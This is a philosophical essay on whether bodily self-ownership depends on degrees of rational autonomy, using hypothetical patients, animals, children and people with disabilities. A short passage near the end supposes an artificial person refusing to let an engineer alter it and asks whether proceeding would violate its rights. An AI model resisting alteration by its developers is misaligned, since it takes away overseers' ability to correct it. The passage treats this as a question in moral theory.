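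With a single threshold at 0.7 instead, Ben's refusal would have no authority at 0.69, and at 0.70 no benefit to others could outweigh it. On the graded scale, the same step raises the strength of his refusal only from 14.8 to 15. Avoiding that jump is the proposal's main attraction. Its defender still has to choose how steeply the strength of a refusal rises, and nothing about autonomy requires the number 20 or a straight line. But a slightly wrong slope would change the strength of each person's refusal only slightly, whereas a slightly misplaced threshold would wrongly give or deny full authority to some people near it.

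Many people seem to think that rights differ in strength. Kahane and Caviola asked 918 people about an epidemic in which doctors could develop a vaccine only by fatally infecting 10 healthy individuals of the same species as those they would save. Some participants answered about humans, others about pigs, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pandas. Among those who named a number of lives saved that would justify killing the 10, the average was 201 for humans and between 51 and 64 for the animals. But 65 per cent said that killing the 10 humans would not be right however many lives it saved, a view closer to Vallentyne's than to Kagan's.

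The survey gives less support to the idea that rights grow stronger with reason. Chimpanzees got less protection than squirrels or pandas. In a smaller study, one group judged killing 10 chimpanzees to save 100, and another judged killing 10 severely cognitively impaired people to save 100 such people, whom the researchers described as less able than the chimpanzees. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), killing the chimpanzees averaged 6.72 and killing the humans 3.64. Participants also showed some reluctance to destroy 10 paintings or chairs to save 100. Hardly anyone thinks that chairs have rights, so the ratings probably reflect a general dislike of destruction as well as beliefs about what the victims are owed.

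Kagan is concerned with harming some people for the good of others, and his scale fits the two hospital patients less well because their surgeon wants to help the patients themselves. Suppose an operation harms the patient by 1 unit of well-being and saves a life worth 500. If refusals are as strong against a person's own good as against the good of strangers, the surgeon may operate on Anna, which is the result most people want. But 500 is also far more than 20, so the surgeon may operate on David against his will. A defender could reply that refusals should become stronger without limit as autonomy approaches some degree between Ben's and Clara's. The surgeon would then have to respect both adults' refusals, but the degree at which a refusal became impossible to override would be a threshold.

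### Two adults with unequal rights

Another problem with the proposal is that if the benefit to strangers is 19, the hospital may take Clara's marrow but not David's. Both are competent adults, and most people would find it outrageous to tell Clara that her body is easier to take from because she reasons a little less well. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. The proposal also implies that if there were beings with three times David's autonomy, they would have a much stronger right to refuse than he does. Kagan thinks people should find that humbling but acceptable. Inequality among ordinary adults is harder to accept, and he offers two replies.

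One reply is that the differences are too small to matter. Kagan says the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the distance between a fly and a person, and people may be justified in ignoring them. He is largely satisfied with this reply, and Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) report it without pressing it further in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, a review essay on his book. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, finds it unsatisfying. Most people believe that competent adults have the same moral status, and being told they may act as if this were so is not enough for them. The reply is even weaker for self-ownership. A scale that runs from flies to people can place all adults close together at the top, but a scale that has to separate a fourteen-year-old from an adult must be fine enough to show differences between adults as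 well.

Kagan's other reply is about the people who have to follow moral rules. He recommends practical realism, which means judging a possible rule by how well it would work for agents with the knowledge and motives that real people have. The more levels of status there were, the harder it would be to tell who belonged where, and the more mistakes people would make. So Kagan predicts that the best rules would recognise only about four to six levels, rather than, say, a hundred. People would usually assign animals to them by species, perhaps with great apes and dolphins near the top and insects at the bottom, and make exceptions in obvious cases, such as a dog that began to discuss its plans for the summer. With so few levels, there would be only one for ordinary adults, so Clara and David would have the same status. Kagan stresses that this is a conjecture, since it depends on facts about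 human abilities that nobody has yet established.

Levels can be added to the example by dividing the scale into three bands, with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and giving everyone in a band the strength of its midpoint. The benefit would then have to exceed 4 for Anna, 11 for Ben and 18 for both adults. Clara gains a little protection and David loses some. But the benefit needed to outweigh Ben's refusal now jumps from 11 to 18 when he reaches 0.7, instead of rising by 0.2, so there are thresholds again. They are smaller than Vallentyne's, because crossing one does not take a person from no authority to full authority. Their justification also differs. Kagan does not have to show that anything morally important happens at 0.7, only that people need a few broad categories and that 0.7 is a convenient place to divide them, even if 0.68 would have done as well.

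This makes the equality of adults depend on ignorance. If a hospital had a quick and reliable test of autonomy, the reason for treating Clara and David alike would be weaker. Kagan admits that there could be more levels if people were better at telling others apart, though he thinks that even two or three times as many would probably leave all normal adults on the same level. Ouyang concludes that practical realism does not solve the problem either. Sorting by species also does not help anyone decide between a child and an adult. On Kagan's account, as Ouyang describes it, a baby's potential to read novels one day can raise its status now. That may be a reason to give more weight to the baby's interests, but it cannot help the baby weigh the risks of an operation. Kagan's levels are a better guide to how much someone counts than to how much someone may decide.

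A defender of graded strength could instead let rights grow stronger only up to a ceiling. If strength stopped rising at 0.8, Clara and David would both have 17, and a person at 0.79 would have 16.8. Crossing the line would change so little that drawing it slightly too high or too low would hardly matter. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a paper on how to justify such lines, calls views hybrid when they combine degrees below a line with equality above it. It argues that a line should mark at most a moderate shift, and that large differences between beings on opposite sides should come from how far each is from it. Kagan worries that it is hard to see why variation in ability should stop counting only within the range found in normal adults. Explaining that is harder than deciding exactly where the ceiling should be.

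### Owning some decisions and not others

Rights that grow wider do not require assigning a value to David's refusal. On this proposal, a person either owns a decision or does not, and owns more decisions as their abilities grow. *What About Children?*, a post on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, defends the proposal using the work of the philosopher Tamar Schapiro. Schapiro thinks children have to decide how to shape themselves as agents before they have the abilities this requires. They get out of this predicament partly through play, acting the part of an agent until they become one. Adults must not get in the way, and where children have "achieved sovereignty over some domain of discretion", adults should not control them. The post's reasons are that making decisions helps children learn to make them and, more importantly, that anyone who can make a certain kind of decision autonomously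 is entitled to have it respected.

The post also complains that teenagers may give informed consent to chemotherapy or a heart transplant but may not have cosmetic surgery, watch certain films or leave school. It argues that if they can make complicated decisions about life and death, they can make simpler and more trivial ones. This assumes that decisions can be ranked from easy to hard on a single scale. A transplant is a grave matter, but the patient usually has doctors to explain it, and the alternative is clear. Accepting a cigarette at a party is trivial on any one evening, but deciding well whether to accept takes some concern for oneself at fifty and the nerve to disappoint one's friends. A fourteen-year-old might be better at the first decision than the second. The four abilities that philosophers call reason may develop at different speeds, so a defender of wider rights has to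 say which of them each decision requires.

Hersum (2020), in *A Rational Theory of the Rights of Children*, compares a child to an estate whose owner has left an encrypted will. The manager must preserve the estate while decoding the will, and must follow each instruction as soon as it becomes readable. On Hersum's view, a guardian must give up authority over each area of life as the child becomes able to express an informed will about it. If guardian and child disagree, a court can listen to the child and judge whether he understands what he is saying. Hersum rejects any single age of majority because people develop at different rates.

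Suppose that deciding whether to be kissed by a relative requires an autonomy level of 0.1, refusing to give bone marrow 0.4, refusing major surgery 0.7, and entering a dangerous drug trial 0.85. Anna may turn away from her aunt, but her refusal to give marrow has no authority of its own. Unless her interests give her a separate right, as Vallentyne thinks they do, any benefit greater than 1 would justify taking her marrow. No benefit would justify taking Ben's, although a surgeon could still override his refusal of surgery for his own good. Clara has authority over the decision about surgery as well.

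Setting a separate line for each decision gives the right answer about both hospital patients, and each line can be justified. A patient who does not understand that she will die without an operation cannot properly refuse it, however capable she is in other matters. That is a better reason for a line than anyone can give for a general score of 0.7. The line is still inexact, because people understand the prospect of their own death to different degrees.

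But David owns the decision about the drug trial and Clara does not, so competent adults are again unequal, because some may not decide certain things for themselves. A short coda in the post raises this problem by asking whether all of us should have rights only where we really are autonomous. A man who is hopeless with money might then lose control of his savings, and someone who always falls for the wrong people might lose the right to marry. The post answers that teenagers probably pass a "threshold of development", after which they should have all the liberties everyone else has. It therefore combines wider rights in childhood with a single threshold at the end of it, and leaves discussion of that threshold for later.

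### One right at a time

Agreeing to give marrow also requires more autonomy than refusing. Ben can refuse because he is afraid of the needle. To consent validly, he has to weigh the strangers' need against the risk to himself and resist pressure from people he loves. This suggests that people could gain the rights that make up self-ownership at different levels of autonomy. The claim against being used could require very little, say 0.1, while the power to waive that claim by consenting could require 0.4, and the power to give something up for good, such as a kidney, 0.75.

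If the claim has full force, no benefit to strangers would justify taking marrow from any of the four. Age affects what each of them can permit the hospital to take. Anna cannot permit it to take marrow, so her agreement would be invalid even if she gave it in return for a doll. Ben can agree to give marrow, which grows back, but not a kidney. Clara and David can agree to either. Anna's protection no longer depends on how well she reasons, which seems right, since a four-year-old should not be easier to use than an adult.

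The table shows how large a benefit would justify taking marrow from each person despite their refusal. "Over 1" means the refusal itself adds no protection.

| How rights depend on autonomy | Anna (0.2) | Ben (0.5) | Clara (0.8) | David (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.7 | over 1 | over 1 | no amount | no amount |
| Rights grow stronger | over 5 | over 11 | over 17 | over 20 |
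| Rights grow wider | over 1 | no amount | no amount | no amount |
| Rights arrive one at a time | no amount | no amount | no amount | no amount |

However, the claim that comes first cannot be an adult's claim against all unpermitted touching, because someone has to carry, wash and dress a baby, who cannot agree to any of it. Hersum therefore narrows the early claim to one against lasting damage to the child's body or mind. From the start, this rules out circumcision for custom's sake but allows a guardian to approve surgery for a dangerous cancer. Hersum concludes that a guardian who hits a child without doing lasting damage does not violate this claim, and he says the child at this stage should be thought of as a thing that can be damaged, not as a person who can be subjugated. Most people who put the claim against assault first would want it to cover a beating that leaves no scar.

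### Children as owners with trustees

The alternative is to give children the whole claim and let someone else exercise the power to waive it. *The natural rights of children* (Block, Smith and Reel, 2014) builds on Rothbard's view that every baby owns itself from birth because it has the potential to become an adult. Parents are trustees with authority over a child they do not own. Their authority ends when the child grows up, and they may never use it to torture or mutilate the child. Like the beneficiary of any trust, a child who can express a preference may ask a court to change the trustee or end the trust.

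Block, Smith and Reel think parents should give up control in stages, starting when toddlers can talk and say what they want, and continuing as they grow. They compare partial emancipation, which comes before full emancipation, to eating in a restaurant. The parents provide food, housing and schooling, and the child follows the house rules in return or finds someone else to live with. Existing law completes the process at eighteen or twenty-one, but they think many children are ready earlier.

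On this model, all four people in the example own themselves equally and differ only in how much of that ownership they exercise themselves. Vitoria thought about a ward's estate in the same way: it belongs to the ward while the guardian runs it. The model also explains why a surgeon may operate on Anna with her parents' consent but may not practise on her for his own benefit, since trustees may use their powers only for the beneficiary.

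The paper's test for taking over these powers is much less convincing. Under it, a person needs a caretaker only if unable to express preferences, and disability alone is not enough. This protects many disabled adults, and drunks who can still say what they want, from unwanted guardians. But a four-year-old who screams that she does not want an operation is clearly expressing a preference. Block, Smith and Reel see the difficulty when they discuss Rothbard's claim that children of any age have an absolute right to run away. They do not want a two-year-old to leave home because he has been denied more ice cream, so they add that a court, advised by psychologists and social workers, must first find that leaving would be in his best interests. This replaces the question of whether he can express a preference with the question of what is best for him. Under their test, a child old enough to state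 a choice could pick her own guardian, as they suggest for a girl of about four in a real case of babies switched at birth. She could then choose who decides about her surgery but not decide about it herself, although choosing a guardian affects far more of her life.

Other passages make it doubtful that the child owns itself in any strong sense. Block, Smith and Reel say that children are "not (yet) full rights bearing entities". They forbid parents to starve a baby while anyone else would take it in, but they hold that if no adult on the planet were willing, it would be permissible to put the baby to death. An ordinary trustee who cannot find a successor does not gain the right to destroy what he holds in trust. A stricter version of the model could drop this conclusion, but it would still have to explain why potential makes a baby an owner. Block, Smith and Reel also provide trustees for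 people who cannot communicate. Some of these people will never be able to reason, so potential does not explain why they own themselves.

The paper acknowledges that there is a continuum between infancy and adulthood, and that neither libertarianism nor any other political philosophy can determine the age at which a child is old enough to choose. Courts have to decide. This moves the boundary problem from who owns a body to who makes decisions about it, which is the question that matters for a child facing surgery.

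### How many lines

Only the proposal that rights strengthen smoothly with autonomy needs no line between degrees of autonomy, but it gives adults unequal rights. Kagan's levels need a few lines. Wider rights need one for each kind of decision, and staged rights need one for each component, including the earliest claim, since even a rule that any degree of autonomy is enough needs a test for whether someone has any. Wider and staged rights can also be combined, because agreeing to a tattoo and agreeing to surgery may require different abilities, as may refusing them. With ten kinds of decision and three rights for each, there would be thirty lines.

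Thirty lines may still be better than one. Each controls much less, so a mistake about the marrow line would take one decision from Ben for a few months, while a mistake about a single threshold would take away his authority over his whole body. Each line can also fit the demands of a particular decision, which a single line for all decisions cannot do. But somebody has to apply them all, and Kagan's point about people's limited ability to sort others applies to thirty lines at least as much as to a hundred levels.

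Whether adults have equal rights depends entirely on where the highest line is drawn. Clara and David have the same rights if the line for donating a kidney is 0.75, but not if it is 0.9. Suppose a careful study concluded that weighing the loss of a kidney takes 0.9. A defender of staged rights could accept that Clara may not donate, or could keep the line at 0.75 so that she and David remain equals. But if the line stayed at 0.75, it would no longer be set by the demands of the decision, and the defender would need some other reason for treating the two of them alike.

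## The case for resting rights over the body on something other than reason

Any theory that rests self-ownership on reason, whether it draws one line or many, has trouble with people who will never reason much. Eve, a fifth example alongside Anna, Ben, Clara and David, is thirty and has a severe intellectual disability. She knows her carers, loves music and hates needles, but she will never understand what an operation is. If a hospital took one of her kidneys for a stranger, nearly everyone would say that it had wronged her, and her ability to reason cannot explain why.

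### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers usually raise this difficulty by comparing people like Eve with animals. Bauer and Svolba's *Justice at the Margins* begins with things most people think they may do to animals but not to one another, such as owning them, having them spayed and sometimes eating them. Defenders of this difference generally point out that humans are rational. The argument against this defence, applied to self-ownership, runs as follows.

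1. A being owns itself if, and only if, it has at least a certain level of rational agency.
2. Some animals meet any level that every human meets.
3. So some humans fall short of any level that no animal meets.
4. So wherever the line falls, either some animals own themselves or some humans do not.

Step (3) is (2) read backwards, so the argument depends on (2), and newborn babies make (2) hard to deny. A newborn can feed, cry and look at faces. A level low enough to include her also includes dogs and pigs, while a level that requires language excludes the baby and Eve along with the dogs. *Animal Rights*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of rights, suggests that the only conspicuous feature that all humans and no other animals share may be membership of the human species.

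Even some people who believe in animal rights object that the comparison describes infants and disabled people crudely and degrades everyone involved. Others fear that it will lead audiences to treat disabled people worse instead of treating animals better. These are good reasons to make the comparison carefully, but they do not count against (2), which is about the ability to reason and implies nothing about anyone's worth.

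The argument shows that nobody can consistently accept (1) and also believe both that all humans own themselves and that no animals do. A defender of (1) can keep it by giving up one of the other two beliefs. Vallentyne gives up the belief that all humans own themselves. On his view Eve does not own herself, but she has rights that protect her well-being, as animals do, so the hospital may not take her kidney. Steiner cannot say this, because he thinks that only beings who can choose have rights at all. The argument therefore does the most damage to theories that give a being's body no protection of its own unless that being can reason.

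### Interests and the capacity to feel

A surgeon who practised on a four-year-old would hurt, frighten and injure her, and that seems enough to explain why he would wrong her. This is the best argument for resting bodily rights on interests, and it applies to anything that can be hurt. Tom Regan, whose 1983 book is a founding text of animal rights theory, held that beings have rights if they have, among other things, desires, memory, feelings and a sense of their own future, so that their lives can go well or badly for them. Others require only sentience. *Animal Rights* points out that a being unable to assess its own actions may have no duties and no right to give informed consent, but still have rights that match its needs. Eve, Anna and a dog would then have bodily rights without owning themselves, because they would have a claim against harmful treatment but no power to waive, sell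 or give away that claim.

Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, defends a similar conclusion but still bases it on agency. He argues that an agent is anything that acts on motivating reasons, whether or not it reflects on them. On his account, feeling pleasure and pain involves having desires, so every sentient animal is an agent in this sense. He concludes that we owe humans and sentient animals equal duties not to hurt them, kill them or restrict their liberty, though stronger duties can outweigh these. In effect he chooses the simplest of the four abilities that philosophers call reason, the pursuit of goals. This protects Eve, but it does not explain why a surgeon must obey David's refusal and not hers, since both of them act on reasons in Wilcox's sense.

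Interest-based accounts have the most trouble with Vallentyne's point that rights protecting only well-being would give an adult's refusal no authority. A defender can add an interest in running one's own life, but Eve has much less of that interest than David, because running a life in this sense takes planning and judgment. So the adult's authority still rests on reason, even though the protection everyone has does not.

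Harmless uses of a body cause another problem. Suppose Eve is under anaesthetic for dental work and a doctor takes a little of her marrow for a stranger. She feels nothing, recovers completely and never finds out. Doing this to Clara without asking would violate her rights. If Eve's rights protect only her well-being, it is hard to say how the doctor has wronged her, yet most people would think he had. A defender could reply that Eve has an interest in not being used that does not depend on her well-being. But then a sheep under anaesthetic would seem to have the same interest, unless something other than feeling distinguishes her from the sheep.

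Basing rights on sentience also requires drawing a line. *Animal Rights* describes a test that Jonathan Birch and colleagues devised in 2021, which looks for eight signs of sentience, including pain receptors, protecting injuries and weighing danger against reward. After they applied it to octopuses, crabs and lobsters, the British government extended its animal welfare law to these animals. Other researchers have found strong evidence of pain in adult flies and cockroaches. Some philosophers say that people should take account of any creature with more than a negligible chance of having rights, but they put the threshold for negligible anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. Still, this uncertainty is mostly about which creatures feel. It is clear why feeling matters, whereas no one has given a comparably clear reason for caring about a particular degree of rational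 agency.

### Belonging to a kind that reasons

The American philosopher Carl Cohen based rights on the kind of being an individual belongs to. Moral capacity, he wrote, is not "a test to be administered to human beings one by one." On his view, Eve has rights because she belongs to a kind that characteristically has moral capacities, and a rat has none because its kind lacks them. According to Bauer and Svolba, a New York court reasoned in much the same way in 2014, when it refused to recognise a captive chimpanzee's right to liberty. The court said that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties and that human beings collectively can, although some are less able to than others.

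This view is attractive because it makes Eve fully Clara's equal, so a doctor who takes marrow from either without permission commits the same wrong. But it is not clear why the abilities of other members of her species should determine what Eve is owed. The fact that human beings characteristically see, for example, does not entitle a blind man to a driving licence.

Bauer and Svolba think the most promising reply appeals to misfortune. People regard it as a grave misfortune that Eve cannot reason, but not that a mouse cannot, because nothing in human nature prevented Eve from reasoning and things could have gone differently for her. A defender of kinds could add that those who lack reason through misfortune should have the same rights as those who have it. Bauer and Svolba answer that this only raises the question of why misfortune should matter morally. A painful experiment would hurt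 the mouse and a human of similar abilities equally, and being unlucky does not by itself seem to entitle anyone to greater respect.

The defender might say instead that it is wrong to exploit a misfortune. Bauer and Svolba ask readers to imagine someone who admits that the condition of people like Eve is a tragedy and proposes to make the best of it by testing drugs on them. The proposal is abominable even though the person making it acknowledges the misfortune. The reason must be that these people have rights, so those rights cannot come from the misfortune.

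Bauer and Svolba's own solution is a social contract. If self-interested people had to agree on a set of rights before knowing what their own lives would be like, they would protect anyone in whom they could recognise themselves, including people whose position they might have occupied. Each could think "that might have been me" of Eve but, Bauer and Svolba argue, not of a cat. This is less arbitrary than Cohen's view, because it gives reasoning people a motive for protecting Eve. But it bases her rights on what other people can imagine about themselves. Bauer and Svolba also have to explain why the contractors know that they are human but not whether they are disabled, since contractors who knew neither would have reason to protect the cat.

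Feser (2004), in *Self-Ownership, Abortion, and the Rights of Children*, bases self-ownership on human nature, so that every human being is a self-owner. Following Aristotle, Feser holds that human beings have certain capacities by nature, and that fulfilling them is what is good for them as rational beings. On this view, someone whose reason is undeveloped or damaged is still a rational being. Feser rejects the phrase "potential person" for a fetus and prefers to call it a person "who hasn't yet fulfilled his potentials."

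In Feser's main thought experiment, a device turns an adult into protoplasm for an hour, after which he returns to normal. The victim is a homeless man with amnesia and no family or friends, so destroying the protoplasm would disrupt no plans and cause no grief. It would still be wrong. Feser concludes that a being that cannot presently think still has its right to life, and that this applies to a fetus at any stage. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only present thought or present plans matter. However, the homeless man was a reasoning person before the device was used on him, as the delirious patient was before his fever, whereas an early fetus has never reasoned. People who think this past matters can accept Feser's verdict about the man but not about the fetus.

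Feser also argues that libertarians already treat people like Eve as self-owners, because they would never allow anyone to kill her or an infant for convenience. But opposing such killing does not require treating them as self-owners. Vallentyne opposes it too, on the ground that they have rights that protect their well-being. To show that Eve owns herself, Feser needs the claim about human nature, which he states but does not defend at length.

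That claim has large consequences because Feser thinks ownership must be more than a formality. He illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who "gave" a friend some trees on condition that the friend did nothing to them and did not stop their previous owners from doing anything to them. Feser argues that people truly own themselves only if they can use their powers, so someone who sucks away all the air around a man violates the man's self-ownership without touching him. Feser takes this idea from the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, though he doubts that Mack would endorse his use of it. On this view, children have a right to an upbringing that develops their abilities, including their moral character, while their parents hold them in trust. The view also applies to fetuses, so it rules out abortion, even after rape. It would also permit governments to ban public behaviour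 that corrupts children, if the behaviour really is immoral.

Most defenders of self-ownership meant the idea to give adults control over their own bodies. Feser's version takes some of that control from pregnant women and gives the fetus rights it cannot exercise. It also does little for Eve, because a right to develop her reason is of no use to her, and her interests would justify any further protection she needs just as well.

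### Rights held in trust for the future adult

Joel Feinberg, in a 1980 essay, based many of a child's rights on the adult she will probably become. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* explains that adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Some belong only to autonomous adults, such as the right to practise a religion of their choice. Others belong mainly to children, including what Feinberg called "rights-in-trust". Other people must save these for the child until she can use them, but can violate them long before then. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to walk there.

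Feinberg's account sets a clear limit on what parents may permit to be done to a child's body. Anna's parents may agree to an appendix operation that she does not want, because it leaves her future choices open. They may not have her sterilised for their own convenience, because that would make a choice for her that should be hers at thirty. Unlike the trustee model of Block, Smith and Reel, Feinberg's account does not depend on the claim that Anna already owns herself.

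Millum argues that the example of the legs is misleading, because cutting off a baby's legs is also an assault on the baby now and would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk. He also considers a more formal argument. When the child becomes autonomous, she will have a right to make certain choices, so others may not make them for her then, and therefore they may not make them for her now. Millum thinks the last step fails, because respecting autonomy means deferring to what an autonomous person decides at the time. If Amitabh refused yesterday to lend Bailu his pen, and would refuse again tomorrow, but agrees today, she may borrow it today. By the same reasoning, others need not defer now to a choice the child will make in twenty years.

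This objection is strongest against attempts to decide how much schooling or how many music lessons parents owe a child. If parents must keep every option open, they owe far too much, and if they need only keep a reasonable range open, Feinberg gives no way to decide which options count. Millum does not think it seriously threatens the idea that children have a claim to develop the capacities they will need as adults. That weaker claim covers much of what matters about the body, since a child will not regain destroyed hands or a destroyed womb by growing up.

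Eve's case is harder because she will never become autonomous, so nobody can hold a right in trust for her future autonomous self. If sterilising Anna is wrong only because of the choice she would have made later, that reason does not apply to Eve, and a defender has to find another in her present interests. Basing rights on the potential to reason covers infants but not people who will never reason. Basing them on membership of a kind that can reason covers both, but it gives some individuals rights because of abilities they will never have.

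### A stage of life

Most people who hold that children lack full authority over their lives think that age matters only as a sign of competence. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, calls this the Standard View and finds it convincing for young children, but doubts that it works between about fourteen and eighteen. Most adolescents meet any standard of reasoning low enough for nearly all adults to meet, and a higher standard would exclude many adults.

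If the Standard View is correct, parents and schools should give up their authority as soon as a teenager reaches minimum competence. But most people want education to do more than produce minimally competent adults, and some of its aims take years longer to achieve. Franklin-Hall calls this the Dilemma of Liberal Education. He thinks we can resolve it by asking whether people have authority over their lives as a whole, including what work to do, whether to have a family and which values to live by. He calls this life authorship. Making a forty-year-old obey her parents would take this authority away, because it would break up a life she was already leading, but making a sixteen-year-old wait does not, as long as everyone knows she will have full authority within a few years. So a mother may be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even if she admits the younger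 one is more mature.

On this account, the age at which adulthood begins is largely a matter of convention, and a society that needs long schooling may set it later. Franklin-Hall argues that the delay must still leave people enough time to choose and order their projects, including having children. An adolescent who is not expected to live long should get adult authority sooner, because he is no longer at the beginning of his life. If people lived as long as Methuselah, an apprenticeship of a century or two might be acceptable. The interference must also be for the young person's benefit, so the argument does not allow a hospital to take Ben's marrow for strangers.

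Franklin-Hall's argument has a good consequence for disabled adults. The Standard View suggests that an adult with an intellectual disability, who is sometimes said to have a "mental age" of thirteen, should be treated like a thirteen-year-old. Franklin-Hall objects that the adult's life is already under way, so others should be very reluctant to overrule him and should help him direct his own life as far as he can. Eve may never be able to decide about surgery, but where and with whom she lives is part of a life she is leading now, so on this reasoning her likes and dislikes should influence that choice more than a small child's would.

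The main difficulty is that someone whose right is postponed does not yet have it. Imagine a sixteen-year-old who understands an operation as well as Clara does and refuses it. If she had the same authority as Clara, the surgeon could not proceed. Franklin-Hall can say that the two are equal over their complete lives, since Clara was once sixteen. That is a reasonable answer about staying at school, where the young person gets her freedom later, but it is less convincing about surgery, because she never gets another chance to refuse that operation. Franklin-Hall limits such cases by forbidding interference that leaves a future adult too few options, and by protecting deep moral and religious convictions at any age. He thinks it wrong, for instance, to force a teenager to have an abortion or to carry a pregnancy to term, but permissible to stop one from imprudently leaving school to become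 an athlete. But an operation that benefits the girl, leaves her options open and violates no deep moral or religious conviction could still go ahead against her will.

Stage of life also does not fully replace reason. Adults still need a minimum of competence before others have to accept their decisions, and lack of competence explains why nobody has to obey a four-year-old. Franklin-Hall gives a reason for making some people who have passed that minimum wait a few years.

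### Mastery without ownership

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that a man can be his own master but not his own property, because he is accountable to the humanity in his own person. According to students' notes from his lectures on ethics, he also argued that only persons own things and only things are property, so anyone who owned himself would have to be a person and a thing at once. He concluded that a person may not sell a finger, even for ten thousand thalers.

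For Kant, being one's own master means that nobody may bind a person more than that person may bind them in return. This principle is enough to forbid a surgeon from operating on David without his consent, so it protects the part of self-ownership that matters most in a hospital. It also explains better than full self-ownership why people may not sell themselves into slavery. And it removes the puzzle of how parents lose ownership of their children, since Kant held that a child is a person from the start, and that its parents never own it but may direct it until it can look after itself.

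The weakest part of Kant's argument is the claim that self-ownership is contradictory. If owning a thing means holding certain rights over it, nothing prevents a person from holding those rights over himself. In Vallentyne's terms, the person Kant calls his own master looks much like a partial self-owner who lacks the power to transfer those rights. Kinsella (2026) reaches Kant's conclusion about slavery while keeping the word "owner". Kinsella argues that a man who has signed a slavery contract still directly controls his body, so he has the best claim to it and the buyer has no right to use force against him.

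People still disagree about what a person may do with their own body. Kant counted even giving away a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth as partial suicide. By that standard, Clara would wrong herself by giving her brother a kidney, which few people now believe.

Kant's position does not answer the argument from marginal cases either, because he rested personhood on reason. *Animal Rights* quotes him as saying that having the idea of "I" raises a human being infinitely above all other creatures on earth, and that animals are things "with which one can do as one likes." Eve may never have the idea of "I" in the sense Kant meant. To count her as a person, a Kantian has to say that she shares in humanity because of her kind, and then answer the objections to Cohen's view. So denying that people own themselves changes which rights a reasoning adult has, but not who qualifies for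 them.

### How libertarians defend the line against animals

Hoppe accepts that only reason can ground rights over the body. In his version of the Robinson Crusoe story, Friday is a gorilla. Crusoe and the gorilla may want to stand in the same place, but they cannot settle the matter by argument. One will drive off or kill the other, which Hoppe considers a technical problem, like keeping out the rain, and not a moral one. This explains why a person need not negotiate with a gorilla, but it also leaves newborns and Eve in the gorilla's position.

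Block (2022) bases rights on species instead. In *Animal Rights from the Perspective of Evictionism*, a reply to Cesario's (2021) attempt to reconcile animal rights with libertarian principles, he argues that a being has rights if it belongs to a species that can articulate a respect and desire for rights. He points out that nobody charges a lion with murder for killing a gazelle, and that if every animal had rights, people would commit murder whenever they walked on insects. The lion example proves little, since nobody charges a two-year-old with murder either, and two-year-olds have rights. The insect example counts against giving rights to every animal, but not against giving them only to animals that can suffer, unless insects can suffer.

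The philosopher Michael Huemer asked Block why species should matter when genus, race and hair colour do not. He added that under homesteading, which Block's libertarianism treats as the way people come to own land, a person does not come to own a field because other humans have cleared other fields. Block answers that coming to own oneself and coming to own land are as different as a bathroom and a living room. Even if they are, the difference does not explain how Eve comes to own herself through what other humans can do.

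Cesario pressed the point with an imaginary race of aliens who look and act exactly like intellectually disabled humans but evolved on another planet and have different DNA. None of them can ask for rights. If species is decisive, torturing Eve is a crime but torturing one of the aliens is not. Block calls this a strong critique but replies that the aliens are like mannequins, or robots built to resemble people, which their owners may treat as they wish. But mannequins feel nothing, while the aliens, if they are like disabled humans in everything except DNA, feel pain, so the comparison leaves out the feature that makes the case difficult.

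Cesario called the question a "continuum problem", one that libertarian principles cannot settle, like the exact age of sexual consent. Block agrees that such problems exist but denies that this is one, because the gap in intelligence between humans and the next most intelligent species is gigantic. He would concede the point if other animals became two, three or perhaps four times as intelligent. But Block is comparing typical members of each species, while the argument from marginal cases compares individuals, and there is no gigantic gap between Eve and a chimpanzee. His reply therefore succeeds only if rights depend on a being's kind, which is the claim in dispute.

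Cesario's compromise is that animals own themselves at least partially. People can become an animal's guardian by caring for it, but not its owner, and they lose guardianship if they stop. Nobody may abuse or starve an animal that someone else is willing to look after. If nobody is willing, a landowner may kill it as the gentlest way of removing it. Cesario took this from libertarian views about children, and Block agrees that he applied them accurately, objecting only that animals have no rights. The compromise therefore shares a defect with the rule for babies in Block, Smith and Reel, because protection that lapses when nobody volunteers is weak, whether it covers a calf, a newborn or Eve.

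Block admits that he finds the torture of animals so wicked that he is tempted to abandon libertarianism on this one point, but he can find no libertarian ground for making it a crime. Vallentyne does not face this choice, because his theory includes rights that do not depend on reason. Defenders of the threshold do better to follow Vallentyne than to insist that Eve's species makes her an owner. They can concede that she does not own herself and base her protection on something other than reason.

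### Reason without feeling

Everyone considered so far can feel, but a being might in principle reason without feeling anything. Vallentyne's robot, which its maker would not own, is both sentient and autonomous, so the example leaves open whether autonomy alone would be enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it could be. They contend that neither of the two capacities that make someone a moral person for Rawls requires sentience. Acting from a sense of justice, for example, means keeping to fair principles even when breaking them would be to one's advantage, and a system that felt nothing could be reliably disposed to do that. They do not think current AI systems have the two capacities, and they doubt that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as human persons. But if an artificial person that felt nothing refused to let an engineer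 alter it, going ahead would violate its rights on Steiner's theory, where only the ability to choose matters, while a theory that rests rights on feeling would give the engineer no reason to stop, because the alteration could not hurt.

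## Whether unequal powers of reason can support equal self-ownership

An adult's refusal still seems to get its special authority from the ability to reason, whatever protects people like Eve. Clara and David both have that ability, and David has more of it. Suppose everyone agrees where the threshold lies and that both of them are above it. Anyone who thinks Clara and David own themselves equally must still answer the following argument.

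1. People own themselves because they have rational agency.
2. David has more rational agency than Clara.
3. If a capacity gives its holder a right, more of that capacity gives a stronger or wider right.
4. So David owns himself more fully than Clara owns herself.

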